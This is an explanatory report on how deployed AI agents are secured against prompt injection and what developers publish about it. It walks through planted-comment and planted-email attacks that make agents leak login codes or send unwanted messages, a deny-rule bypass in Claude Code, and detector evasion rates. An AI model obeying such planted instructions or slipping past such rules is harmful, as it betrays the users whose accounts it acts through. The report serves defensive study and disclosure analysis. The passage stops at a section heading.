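# Public disclosure of security designs and benchmarks for deployed AI agents

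## What does it take to secure an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools may include a browser, a terminal or an email account, and the agent usually has the same permissions as the person who set the task. Securing an agent means making sure it does only what that person wanted, even when a stranger wrote some of what it reads. Companies that deploy agents publish some of their security work as design descriptions, source code, models trained to spot attacks, and benchmarks. They also publish test results in system cards, which are developers' reports on the properties, tests and safeguards of a model or product.

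Much of that material concerns one kind of attack, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent carries them out. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also covers corrupted memory, compromised tools, and accidents in which an agent misreads a harmless request. But planted instructions exploit the way every current agent works, and nobody has a complete fix.

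### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, context, permissions and limits. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model returns a message without a tool call.

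The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as reading a file or opening a website. Ordinary code in the harness can therefore inspect or refuse any action before it happens. But the loop has a built-in weakness, because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's next input.

### Instructions and data in one context

Each item in a Codex prompt is labeled with a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such labels protect only weakly. (The paper is the response of Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, to a US government request for information on agent security.) The application marks the roles with special tokens and then flattens everything into a single sequence. Training teaches the model to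 give some parts of the sequence more authority, but nothing inside the model enforces the difference. Models also tend to give extra weight to recent text, such as a web page the agent has just fetched.

Older software mostly solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the field as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent safeguard, because a model only predicts the next token and doesn't separate data from instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and advises designers to treat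 the model as a privileged assistant that outsiders can always confuse.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalled naming prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. The term now covers two kinds of attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker supplies the input and tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the agent will read, to make it act against its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, which they could steer with text hidden from the user on a web page. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish the two forms by the attacker's access. An indirect attacker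 has no contact with the agent and can only plant content that the agent may read, so the attacker could be almost anyone if the agent browses the web.

### One planted comment, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a forum thread while their mailbox is open in the same browser. One comment in the thread tells AI assistants to find a private message and post it as a reply. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which returns a call to open the thread. The harness opens it and appends the page to the prompt, which now contains both the request and the comment. If the model follows the comment, it next returns a call to search the mailbox. The harness runs the search, because the mailbox is a permitted tool, and appends the message it finds. The model then returns a call to post the message as a reply, and after that the summary the user wanted.

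The attacker has broken no password and exploited no bug in the browser. Every call lay within the agent's permissions.

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrated nearly this case in August 2025 against Comet, Perplexity's browser. The user pressed a button to summarise a Reddit page that contained a hidden comment. The agent then collected the user's email address and a one-time login code and posted both as a reply, which was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. The web's rules for keeping one site's data from another did not help, because the agent was acting through the user's own logins. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser assistant, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and patched it. Brave later reported that the patch had not fully dealt with attacks of this kind.

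### Three conditions for data theft

Willison, a software developer who has collected dozens of such cases, attributed them to three conditions, all of which the forum attack requires: the agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out.

One defense is to remove the private data by running the agent in a browser with no logins. The model may still follow the comment, but it has no mailbox to search. Another is to remove the untrusted content by admitting only text from authors the user trusts, which keeps the comment out of the prompt. This would ruin a forum summary, though an email agent could work that way with known senders. A third is to let the agent read the thread and the mailbox but prevent it from posting, sending or contacting an outside server. The private message then enters the prompt, but the agent cannot send it anywhere.

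Restricting how an agent can send data out takes more care than it seems to, because the agent can leak stolen text in the address of a page it requests or an image it loads. Even so, Willison considers outgoing data the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent far less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting, takes this approach by limiting browsing to stored copies of pages and switching off agent mode and some other features. OpenAI notes that planted text can still reach the model and make an answer wrong.

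Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. An agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session, and one that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta widened the second property to include access to sensitive systems and the third to include changing anything, so the rule also covers harms other than data theft, such as an injected payment or deletion. But many tasks people want agents to do require all three properties. An assistant that answers email has to read strangers' messages, know the user's affairs and send replies. Developers of such agents have to add defences elsewhere in the loop.

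### Where a defence can sit

The first place for a defence is the model, which developers train to rank instructions by role so that it treats the planted comment as part of the thread and keeps summarising. Li and colleagues report that newer models do this better than older ones, but that a text's tone and structure often influence a model more than the text's role does. They add that most tests of this skill use conflicts that have little to do with security, such as contradictory instructions about capitalisation or output length.

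A detector is a separate model that checks content for injections, typically before the agent reads it. Detectors do well against attacks that resemble their training examples. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called PIGuard on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. PIGuard blocked every attack from a fixed list, but 28% of attempts succeeded when the attack was adaptive, meaning it was revised in response to the defence. Attacks succeeded most often when the user let the content determine the agent's actions, such as by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. In these cases, the planted text can look like ordinary data, so a filter that looks for commands can miss it.

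Permissions come next, at the point where the harness turns the model's text into action. The harness can withhold a tool, restrict whom the agent may write to, or stop and ask the user. Asking the user quickly becomes less effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from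 fatigue, which the Frontier Model Forum and Perplexity both warn about.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent's code can reach. It reduces the damage a fooled model can do, but doesn't make the model harder to fool. It also restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the agent's own command-line tool, while tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits. In the forum example, sandboxing the agent's code would not help if the mailbox tool ran outside the sandbox.

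Monitoring is the last place to defend an agent, and it often detects attacks after they have happened. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries to get an injection working, so a run of failed tool calls can expose an attack before it succeeds. Complete logs reduce privacy, however, because an email agent's logs would include the emails it handles.

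### Probabilistic defences and deterministic controls

Model training and detectors are probabilistic defenses. They lower the chance that an attack works by an amount that depends on the attack, and an attacker can keep rephrasing. Willison therefore dismisses products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he writes is a failing grade in web security.

A deterministic control is a rule in ordinary code that gives the same answer whatever the model has been persuaded to do. Examples include a list of permitted recipients, a cap on payments, and a sandbox with no network connection. If the harness refuses all posting during a summary task, the planted comment can't cause a post, however it is worded. User confirmation is only partly deterministic, because code can guarantee that the question appears but not that the user considers it carefully.

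A deterministic rule can still be wrong, and if it has a gap, it fails every time someone finds that gap. Willison described a case from January 2026 in which an Anthropic agent could send data only to a short list of web domains, but one of those domains also accepted uploads to an attacker's account. Rules are also hard to write for open-ended work. Li and colleagues point out that if a design fixes the agent's permitted steps in advance, somebody has to specify every legitimate sequence of actions, and users keep asking for new ones.

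The two industry documents give similar advice. Perplexity's response recommends using all the layers at once, including at least one deterministic layer whose decisions do not depend on a language model. It rates permission lists and user confirmation as the most mature defences, and considers neither detection nor model training reliable alone. The Frontier Model Forum also advises against relying on detection alone, but adds that using only deterministic controls may make agents much less useful. Both documents represent the views of companies that sell agents. David C, who does not represent such companies, goes further and says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

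### Attack success, false positives and utility

Most published results use a few measures. One is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker achieves their goal. In the forum example, the attack succeeds if the private message appears in a reply. If the comment only garbles the summary, the attempt counts as a failure because the attacker's goal is unmet, even though the user has lost something.

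Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with its defences switched on. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, measures it both with and without an attack under way. Utility should be reported alongside every attack success rate, because an agent can prevent every attack by refusing all work. In *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, a guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32.

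A false positive is a harmless item that a detector flags as an attack. Even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones, because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose that 100 pages in a million contain an injection, and that a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the clean pages. It will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 95 will be real. If the harness discards every flagged page, users lose roughly a hundred good pages for each attack stopped. Two of the filters that Ma and colleagues tested, including PIGuard, cut utility by a quarter to a half on every model because they removed harmless content that the agent needed for its task.

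## What do companies publish about agent security, and what do they leave out?

Measuring the attack success rate of a commercial agent takes access, time and money, so most people depend on what the developer chooses to publish. Developers publish seven main kinds of material, and each lets readers check something different.

| Form | What a reader can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Design post | Whether the defence makes sense on paper, and which attacks it leaves out | Whether the product works as described |
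| Technical paper | How the company tested a method, and against what alternatives | Whether the product uses the same version |
| Source code | Which rules the harness enforces | How the model behaves, and what runs on the company's servers |
| Model weights | How a released detector handles the reader's own attacks | Whether the company runs the same detector with the same settings |
| Benchmark data | What the test attacks look like, and how other systems score on them | How the agent copes with attacks outside the set |
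| System card | Which attacks the developer tried, and what results it reports | Whether anyone else would get the same results |
| Compliance certificate | That an auditor examined the company's general security controls | Whether a planted comment can hijack the agent |

Source code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are especially useful because readers can run their own tests without asking the company. But a company can release one part of an agent and keep the rest closed. Perplexity, for example, released BrowseSafe, a detector for injections in web pages, but its Comet browser remains closed source.

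Compliance certificates are the easiest disclosures to read too much into. SOC 2, a common one, is an auditor's report on how a company protects customer data, and a company can earn it without anyone testing whether its agent can be hijacked. Lists of security frameworks don't show that an agent was tested either. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, has a trust page called *Breeze Agents* that lists the same three frameworks for each of fourteen agents, from one that summarises phone calls to one that contacts potential customers. The frameworks are general guides to AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency, and OWASP, a software security nonprofit. A buyer can infer that HubSpot has considered prompt injection, which is first on OWASP's list of risks, but the page gives no test results.

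System cards give test results, though often for the model alone. A model that is safe in one harness can be dangerous in another that gives it different tools, memory or permissions. Buyers need results for the whole agent, but few developers publish them.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents disclose. Twelve are chat applications with tools, including Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Five are browser agents, and thirteen are enterprise platforms on which businesses set up their own agents. The researchers looked for 45 items of information on each agent, from its price to its emergency stop, for a total of 1,350 fields. They used only public information and correspondence with developers, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025, and did not test any agent. A second researcher reviewed every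 entry.

Eight of the 45 fields in the Index for each agent concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, internal test results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%) were empty, compared with 8% of the other fields.

General assurances were much more common than evidence about a particular agent:

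| What the developer had published | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Compliance with some security or privacy standard | 25 |
| A bug bounty or another way to report flaws | 18 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A description of sandboxing | 9 |
| An open-source harness | 7 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

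Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Companies did not disclose much more about the more autonomous agents. According to the University of Cambridge's press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of those came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

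Staufer and colleagues count four system cards, for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. Elsewhere in the paper, they list a dedicated card only for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and their entry for Claude Code cites the card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5.

Among enterprise platforms, 66% of safety fields were empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Several of the chat agents come from large AI developers, which already publish system cards. Enterprise vendors mostly treat safety as compliance and data protection, and often leave the guardrails to the customer who sets up the agent. The customer usually can't inspect the underlying model and the vendor can't foresee every use, so neither can test the whole system. The press release, issued before the researchers revised their figures,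 gave 64% for browser agents and 63% for enterprise platforms. There are only five browser agents, so a single field for one agent changes that group's figure by 2.5 percentage points, and the order of the two groups means little.

### Claude Code, Comet and Breeze

Claude Code was the only agent in the AI Agent Index with all eight safety fields filled. According to its entry, Anthropic trains the model to refuse malicious instructions and scans untrusted content for injections. The agent can only read files until the user approves further actions, and an optional sandbox restricts its commands' access to files and the network. The entry provides less evidence that these defences work. Four of the eight fields (risks evaluated, internal results, third-party testing and benchmarks) cite the same document about the model, the Opus 4.5 system card. For third-party testing, the source is the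 card's section on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company.

The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry places Perplexity's browser at the highest of five autonomy levels, where the user mostly watches, but has no information for half of the safety fields. It reads "None found" for sandboxing, internal results, third-party testing and benchmark scores. Perplexity had published research on detecting injections, but no results for the browser as a whole. The entry does record a bug bounty and safeguards against prompt injection, including BrowseSafe. It also lists the hidden-comment attack that Brave demonstrated and a concern about a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer.

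HubSpot's Breeze agents work mainly inside a company's own customer database, which limits the harm they can do elsewhere. By default they ask for approval before acting, but agents that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can run without approval. HubSpot uses PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta, and hired PacketLabs for a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Staufer and colleagues could not find the test's method or results.

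In its rating *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, the security company Adversa AI states that PacketLabs found prompt injection had not been fully fixed. This claim may be unreliable, since the same page gives two different overall scores for Breeze, 4.01 and 2.93, and outsiders can't verify the finding without the test report.

### What an empty field means

An empty field in the Index means that the researchers found no public information, so the defence or test may still exist. The Index uses the label "None" for confirmed absence.

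Comet's entry for third-party testing shows why the distinction matters. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser before its launch in July 2025. In April 2025, the testers showed that they could extract a user's email from Gmail when the user asked for a summary of a page the testers controlled. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) made this work public on 20 February 2026, the same day as the Cambridge press release. At the Index's cut-off date, the test was about eight months old and still unpublished.

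In December 2025, the researchers sent each company its draft entries and gave it four weeks to fill such gaps and correct errors, but they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The Index may also miss documents in languages other than English and Mandarin, which could make some developers look more secretive than they are. It leaves out agents built for a single purpose and favours large companies, so it provides little information about small ones. The field for known incidents is ambiguous because an agent with no public incidents may have had none, or its incidents may not have been disclosed.

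Some entries no longer reflect what is public. The Trail of Bits audit fills Comet's field for third-party testing, though the firm's post gives no success rates or results from a retest after the fixes. Anthropic has published several system cards since the one for Opus 4.5. The Index lists Claude Code's source code as closed, but it leaked in March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026) covers the launch of Perplexity's sandbox, SPACE, but this doesn't fill Comet's sandboxing field because SPACE serves a different agent, Perplexity Computer.

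### Selective disclosure as marketing

Staufer and colleagues see these gaps as a weak form of "safety-washing", in which developers publish high-level safety principles but are selective about the evidence. Developers had a general safety framework for half of the agents but had published internal safety results for only five. These counts can't establish a motive, since a small company may have run no tests worth publishing.

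The large AI developers run security tests but choose to publish different amounts about them. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared four developers' disclosures after Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic gave results for four settings, including a browser, where attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for the connectors that link the model to other services, and the test used attacks that OpenAI already knew. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no attack success rate. Meta had tested its released guardrails on the public benchmark AgentDojo, but not on a product.

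Anthropic's 31.5% was the highest rate any of the companies published that spring. A careless comparison makes companies that publish no rate look better than those that publish a high one. Good results, however, bring favorable publicity. When Anthropic later reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder ran an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

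Even companies that disclose a lot choose what to measure and report. In a comparison from the time of Opus 4.6, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had dropped its measure of direct prompt injection. Anthropic argued that indirect injection matters more to businesses, which is reasonable, but the change made it harder to compare results from one year to the next. VentureBeat also reported in that article that Google called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" but gave only improvements relative to its older models, so outsiders can't tell how often attacks still succeed.

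When a company voluntarily publishes a result that makes it look bad, that result is more credible than a lone success. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 stated that the model did worse than its predecessor against injections in coding. OpenAI published scores that fell from 0.998 to 0.963 between two models, though it didn't describe the change as a step backwards.

### The case for publishing

The classic argument for publishing a security design comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Deterministic controls can meet a similar standard. If a sandbox has no network connection, an attacker who reads its source code still can't send data out. A detector fits the principle less well because it has no secret key. An attacker who has its weights can test phrasings in private until one gets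 through.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported on 31 March that Anthropic had released the source code of Claude Code by mistake. The leak contained roughly 512,000 lines, according to TechSpot. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the leak exposed no customer data or credentials.

Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) appeared two days later and invoked Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Users of Claude Code can write rules that block particular commands, but the harness stopped applying those rules to chains of commands above a certain length. Researchers found this limit by examining the leaked code, Salmon (2026) reported in *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows*. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic had introduced the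 limit because checking long commands froze the interface. Beyond it, the harness asked the user for approval instead, which is weak protection because users approve nearly all such prompts. Anthropic appears to have fixed the flaw two version numbers after the leaked one.

The flaw existed before the leak, and secrecy had mainly kept reviewers from seeing it. But the leak also exposed it to potential attackers before Anthropic had a fix. A company that chooses to publish can avoid most of that risk by letting reviewers examine the material first.

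Companies can get outside review without publishing. Trail of Bits worked privately for Perplexity, whose security lead credited the firm with helping to identify and close gaps before launch. A month after the launch, Brave's researchers still used a hidden comment to steal a login code. A public product or design can attract many more teams than a private audit, which brings in one team for a limited time.

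Publishing also lets companies share defences. For example, by using PurpleLlama, HubSpot could add a layer of protection to Breeze without building one from scratch. But an attacker who learns to get past a shared tool may be able to use the same trick on every product that relies on it.

So far, there is less evidence for the argument from customer trust. VentureBeat advised buyers to treat an agent as untested in any setting for which the vendor has published no rate. If most buyers did this, vendors would lose sales by not publishing. The gaps in the Index suggest that many developers don't expect to lose sales this way.

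### The case for withholding

The strongest reason to withhold details is that attackers adapt to what they read. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Agent Security Risks* cites an independent test in which 36% of attempts got past BrowseSafe, Perplexity's detector, by disguising the text of the attack. An attacker could have run the same test. But the test also gave Perplexity something to fix and Comet's users a warning they would not have had if Perplexity had kept the detector secret.

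Publishing the text of successful attacks is riskier than publishing a defence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) analysed a large public competition to attack AI agents and found that successful attacks transferred readily from one model to another. An attack that a company publishes after fixing its own product may therefore still work on someone else's. Even a list of missing safeguards might help attackers choose a target. Staufer and colleagues considered this objection to their Index and answered that they had used only public information and revealed no new vulnerabilities, and that buyers and regulators need to know where the gaps are.

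The Claude Code leak also caused harm unrelated to flaws in the code. According to the security company Trend Micro, within 24 hours criminals had set up fake code repositories that used interest in the leak to spread password-stealing malware. This is a better argument against leaks than against openness, since an official public copy would probably have reduced demand for unofficial ones.

Another worry is that once a benchmark's attacks are public, they can end up in the training data of a model or detector, by accident or on purpose. Its score then rises even if it is no better at stopping new attacks. In the test by Ma and colleagues, the detector PIGuard blocked every attack from a fixed list but let many adaptive ones through. A perfect score on known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop new ones, though the result doesn't prove that PIGuard had trained on the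 list.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. VentureBeat (2026) called the Claude Code leak a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" for a company with reported annualised revenue of $19 billion. However, OpenAI and Google publish the harnesses of Codex and Gemini CLI, which compete directly with Claude Code, so a company can evidently sell a coding agent without keeping its harness secret. A company still worried about rivals could publish only the code that enforces permissions, which security reviewers need most.

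### Publishing methods and holding back test items

Most of the good reasons for secrecy apply to particular attacks and test items, and much less to the design of a defence or the method of a test. A company can therefore describe how it tested an agent, how many attempts it allowed and what counted as success, while keeping the attacks private.

Anthropic's browser test for Opus 4.8 used 129 web environments that the company had held out of training, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic published the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. Researchers could build a similar test from this description, but they could not rerun Anthropic's own.

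Another option is to delay publication. Trail of Bits published its techniques about ten months after demonstrating them, which gave Perplexity time to respond. But people who started using Comet in the meantime didn't know what the testers had found.

Holding back test items also means readers have to trust whoever holds them, and they have more reason to if the holder is not the company being tested. Anthropic's system cards include results on an agent benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Outside testers like these can run the same unseen attacks against several developers' models, although a developer whose model does badly may still be free to leave the score out of its system card.

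## How do published browser-agent designs limit hijacking?

A browser agent can often use every site where its user is logged in, so one hijacking can expose email, bank accounts and work systems together. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google tries to prevent this in Gemini in Chrome, an agent that clicks, types and moves between sites. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, published the design in December 2025, while the agent was still in preview. The design extends a rule that browsers already enforce between websites.

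### Web origins

A web origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port number, and usually identifies one website. A shop and a webmail service have different origins. An advertisement that the shop's page loads from another company's server into an iframe (a page displayed inside another) also has its own origin. Under the same-origin policy, the browser prevents code from one origin from reading another origin's content, so a malicious page in one tab can't read the email open in another. Chrome's Site Isolation strengthens this protection by running different sites in separate processes.

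An agent undermines the same-origin policy because it reads pages from many origins into one context. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each origin as a separate trust zone with its own private data. Once text from two zones is in the same prompt, the browser no longer keeps them apart. Li and colleagues note that data used to cross between sites mainly through human actions, and browser designers assumed that people could judge the risk. According to Parker, an attacker who controls an unrestricted agent can effectively bypass Site Isolation.

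### The layers in Chrome

A Gemini model called the planner reads the page and proposes the next action. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, which directs the model to follow instructions from the user and the system over anything on the page. Both measures make hijacking less likely but can't rule it out, and Google designed the other layers on the assumption that the planner will sometimes be hijacked.

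A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action before the browser carries it out and rejects any that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a planted comment can't reach it directly. After a rejection, the critic gives the planner feedback so it can try something else, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user. Parker credits part of the idea to CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that separates trusted planning from untrusted data.

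The metadata still describe an action that the planner chose, so an attacker who controls the planner has some influence over what reaches the critic. Parker does not list what the metadata include, which matters most when the agent types free text into a form. The critic can't detect a private message in that text if the metadata leave the text out, but including it would expose the critic to words that an attacker may have shaped.

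Chrome's design also keeps two lists of origins for each session. The planner may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. If an iframe's origin is on neither list, its content never reaches the model. Before the planner can add a new origin, a gating function must approve it as relevant to the task. Like the critic, the gating function receives no untrusted web content. The planner can also draw on pages that the user has shared in the session.

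The browser enforces these lists deterministically by withholding content from sites not on them. But Parker describes the check on new origins as a variant of the critic, so a model decides whether to add a new site. An attacker's text can't change how the browser enforces the lists, but if the model wrongly approves a site, the agent gains access to it.

To prevent leaks through web addresses, Chrome restricts the addresses that the model writes to known, public ones. This check is deterministic.

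In Chrome, a detector scans every page the agent sees. It runs in parallel with the planner, so the planner may read an injection before the detector flags it. Chrome then blocks actions based on the flagged content.

Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm some steps, such as opening a banking or medical site, which code identifies by checking a list of sensitive sites. The agent also needs the user's permission to sign in through Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential action. The pause isn't guaranteed, because a model may have to recognise that the action is consequential.

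### A shopping task with a planted review

Suppose a user asks the agent to read a recipe on one site and put the ingredients in a basket on a grocer's site. The user is also logged in to webmail. On the grocer's page for flour, an attacker has posted a review with instructions for AI agents.

The gating function allows the agent to read the recipe site and to read and write on the grocer's site. It would block instructions placed in a third-party advertisement, because the agent isn't allowed to read from the advertisement's origin. The instructions in the review still reach the agent, because the review is part of the grocer's own page and origin sets don't distinguish between different authors on the same website.

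The detector scans the page while the planner reads it, and if it recognises the injection, the attack ends. If it misses the injection and the planner is fooled, the outcome depends on what the review asks for:

- **Fetching a message from the user's webmail.** The planner proposes opening the webmail site, and the gating function should refuse because groceries don't require email. A model makes that decision, but it hasn't read the review.
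- **Sending the user's delivery address to the attacker inside a web address.** Code blocks the request because the resulting web address is not a known public one. The wording of the review makes no difference.
- **Adding gift cards to the basket.** The grocer's site is writable, so the origin sets allow it. The critic should reject the action because the recipe doesn't call for gift cards. If it doesn't, the agent should still stop at the payment page, where the user can check the basket.
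- **Choosing an overpriced brand of flour.** The user asked for flour, so the metadata may look entirely normal. The user would have to notice the brand or the price.

The last attack is the least harmful but the hardest to stop. Li and colleagues classify a similar case as a breach of integrity: an agent buys from one vendor although another offers the same quality for less.

### Attacks within permitted sites

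OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses attacks in terms of a source, which gives the attacker influence over the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Chrome's origin sets work best when the source, the private data and the sink are on different sites. If they are all on one site that the task requires, the sets provide no protection.

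OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker found against Atlas, its browser at the time. The attack took place entirely inside the user's mailbox. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

In Chrome, the same task would require a writable mailbox, so the agent would depend on the planner's training, the detector, the critic and the confirmation before sending. The critic would have a good chance of stopping this attack, because a resignation is not an out-of-office reply. If the user had asked the agent to deal with all unread email, the critic would have less to compare the action with. OpenAI advises against such broad requests for this reason.

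A hijacked planner can also move data between permitted sites, or publish it on one of them. For example, it could type the user's delivery address into a public review on the grocer's site. The critic or a confirmation might stop this, but neither the origin sets nor the check on web addresses would. Parker therefore claims only that the sets limit leaks between sites.

### What Google has disclosed since

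Parker acknowledges that Google had "initially implemented a simpler version" of the origin design, which tracked only the read-writable set. Parker does not explain whether Chrome left reading unrestricted, so that an injection in an advertisement could reach the planner, or made every readable site writable, so that a hijacked planner could click and type on the recipe site. Parker says Google started simply because it needed to see how the restrictions affected real tasks.

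Parker does not report an attack success rate or how often the critic or the gating function blocks legitimate actions. Google does measure attack success rates. Its automated system builds malicious test sites, starting from researchers' attacks and using language models to produce more, and engineers use the resulting rates to judge changes to Chrome.

Google described the design again for business customers in August 2026, with the same critic, origin restrictions and requests for human approval (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*). Berschadski writes that if an injection tries to hijack the agent, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". This claim is stronger than Parker's, and Berschadski gives no test results for it. Berschadski also does not mention the read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google has built the full design.

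Chrome's main additions are controls for employers. Chrome can block unauthorised transfers of sensitive data to public language models, and the agent can't open or export anything the employee isn't authorised to. These rules limit what a hijacked agent can reach, though an employee's ordinary access may be enough for a serious theft. Chrome's history also labels pages the agent opened in the background, which should help in investigating an attack.

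### Other browser agents

OpenAI has replaced its first design, Atlas. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the company would retire Atlas on 9 August, less than a year after launching it. Its successors include a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and a cloud browser, which runs on a separate, remote computer, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

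Anthropic offers a Chrome extension and describes its current defences in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Brave is testing an agent in its own browser. Microsoft has an experimental consumer feature in Edge called Browse with Copilot, and Windows Report's *Microsoft Tests New Agentic AI Controls in Edge for Business* describes a limited preview for companies.

Perplexity has published less about Comet's architecture. The MIT AI Agent Index summarises what the agent can observe as "Web data and user inputs" and what it can do as "Actions in the browser". The Hans India's *Perplexity's Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reports that Comet asks for permission before logging in or buying something. The coded limits that Li and colleagues recommend are general advice and do not describe Comet's design.

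The table compares the six designs. Companies rarely say which rules they enforce in code, so the last column includes controls whose descriptions imply enforcement in code.

| Agent | What the model may see | What it may do | Who approves | What code enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Relevant sites, including logged-in ones, and pages the user shares | Click and type on approved sites | Models check sites and actions; the user confirms sign-ins, payments and messages | Origin lists, public-address check, list of sensitive sites |
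| ChatGPT cloud browser | Pages in a remote browser, including accounts the user signs in to there | Click and fill in forms on supported sites | The user approves new sites by default, and consequential actions | Separation from the user's own browser; passwords hidden from the model |
| Claude in Chrome | Text and screenshots from its tabs, with the user's logins | Click, type and navigate, but not make purchases | A classifier or the user, depending on the mode | Blocked sites; administrators' site lists |
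| Comet | Web pages, including logged-in ones | Act in the browser | The user, for logins and purchases | Not specified |
| Brave AI browsing | Pages in a separate profile | Browse, except on blocked pages | A second model checks actions; the user approves risky ones | Separate profile; blocked pages |
| Copilot in Edge | Pages on permitted sites | Act on those sites | The user, or the IT department in the business version | Site lists and blocks |

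### Logged-in and separate browsers

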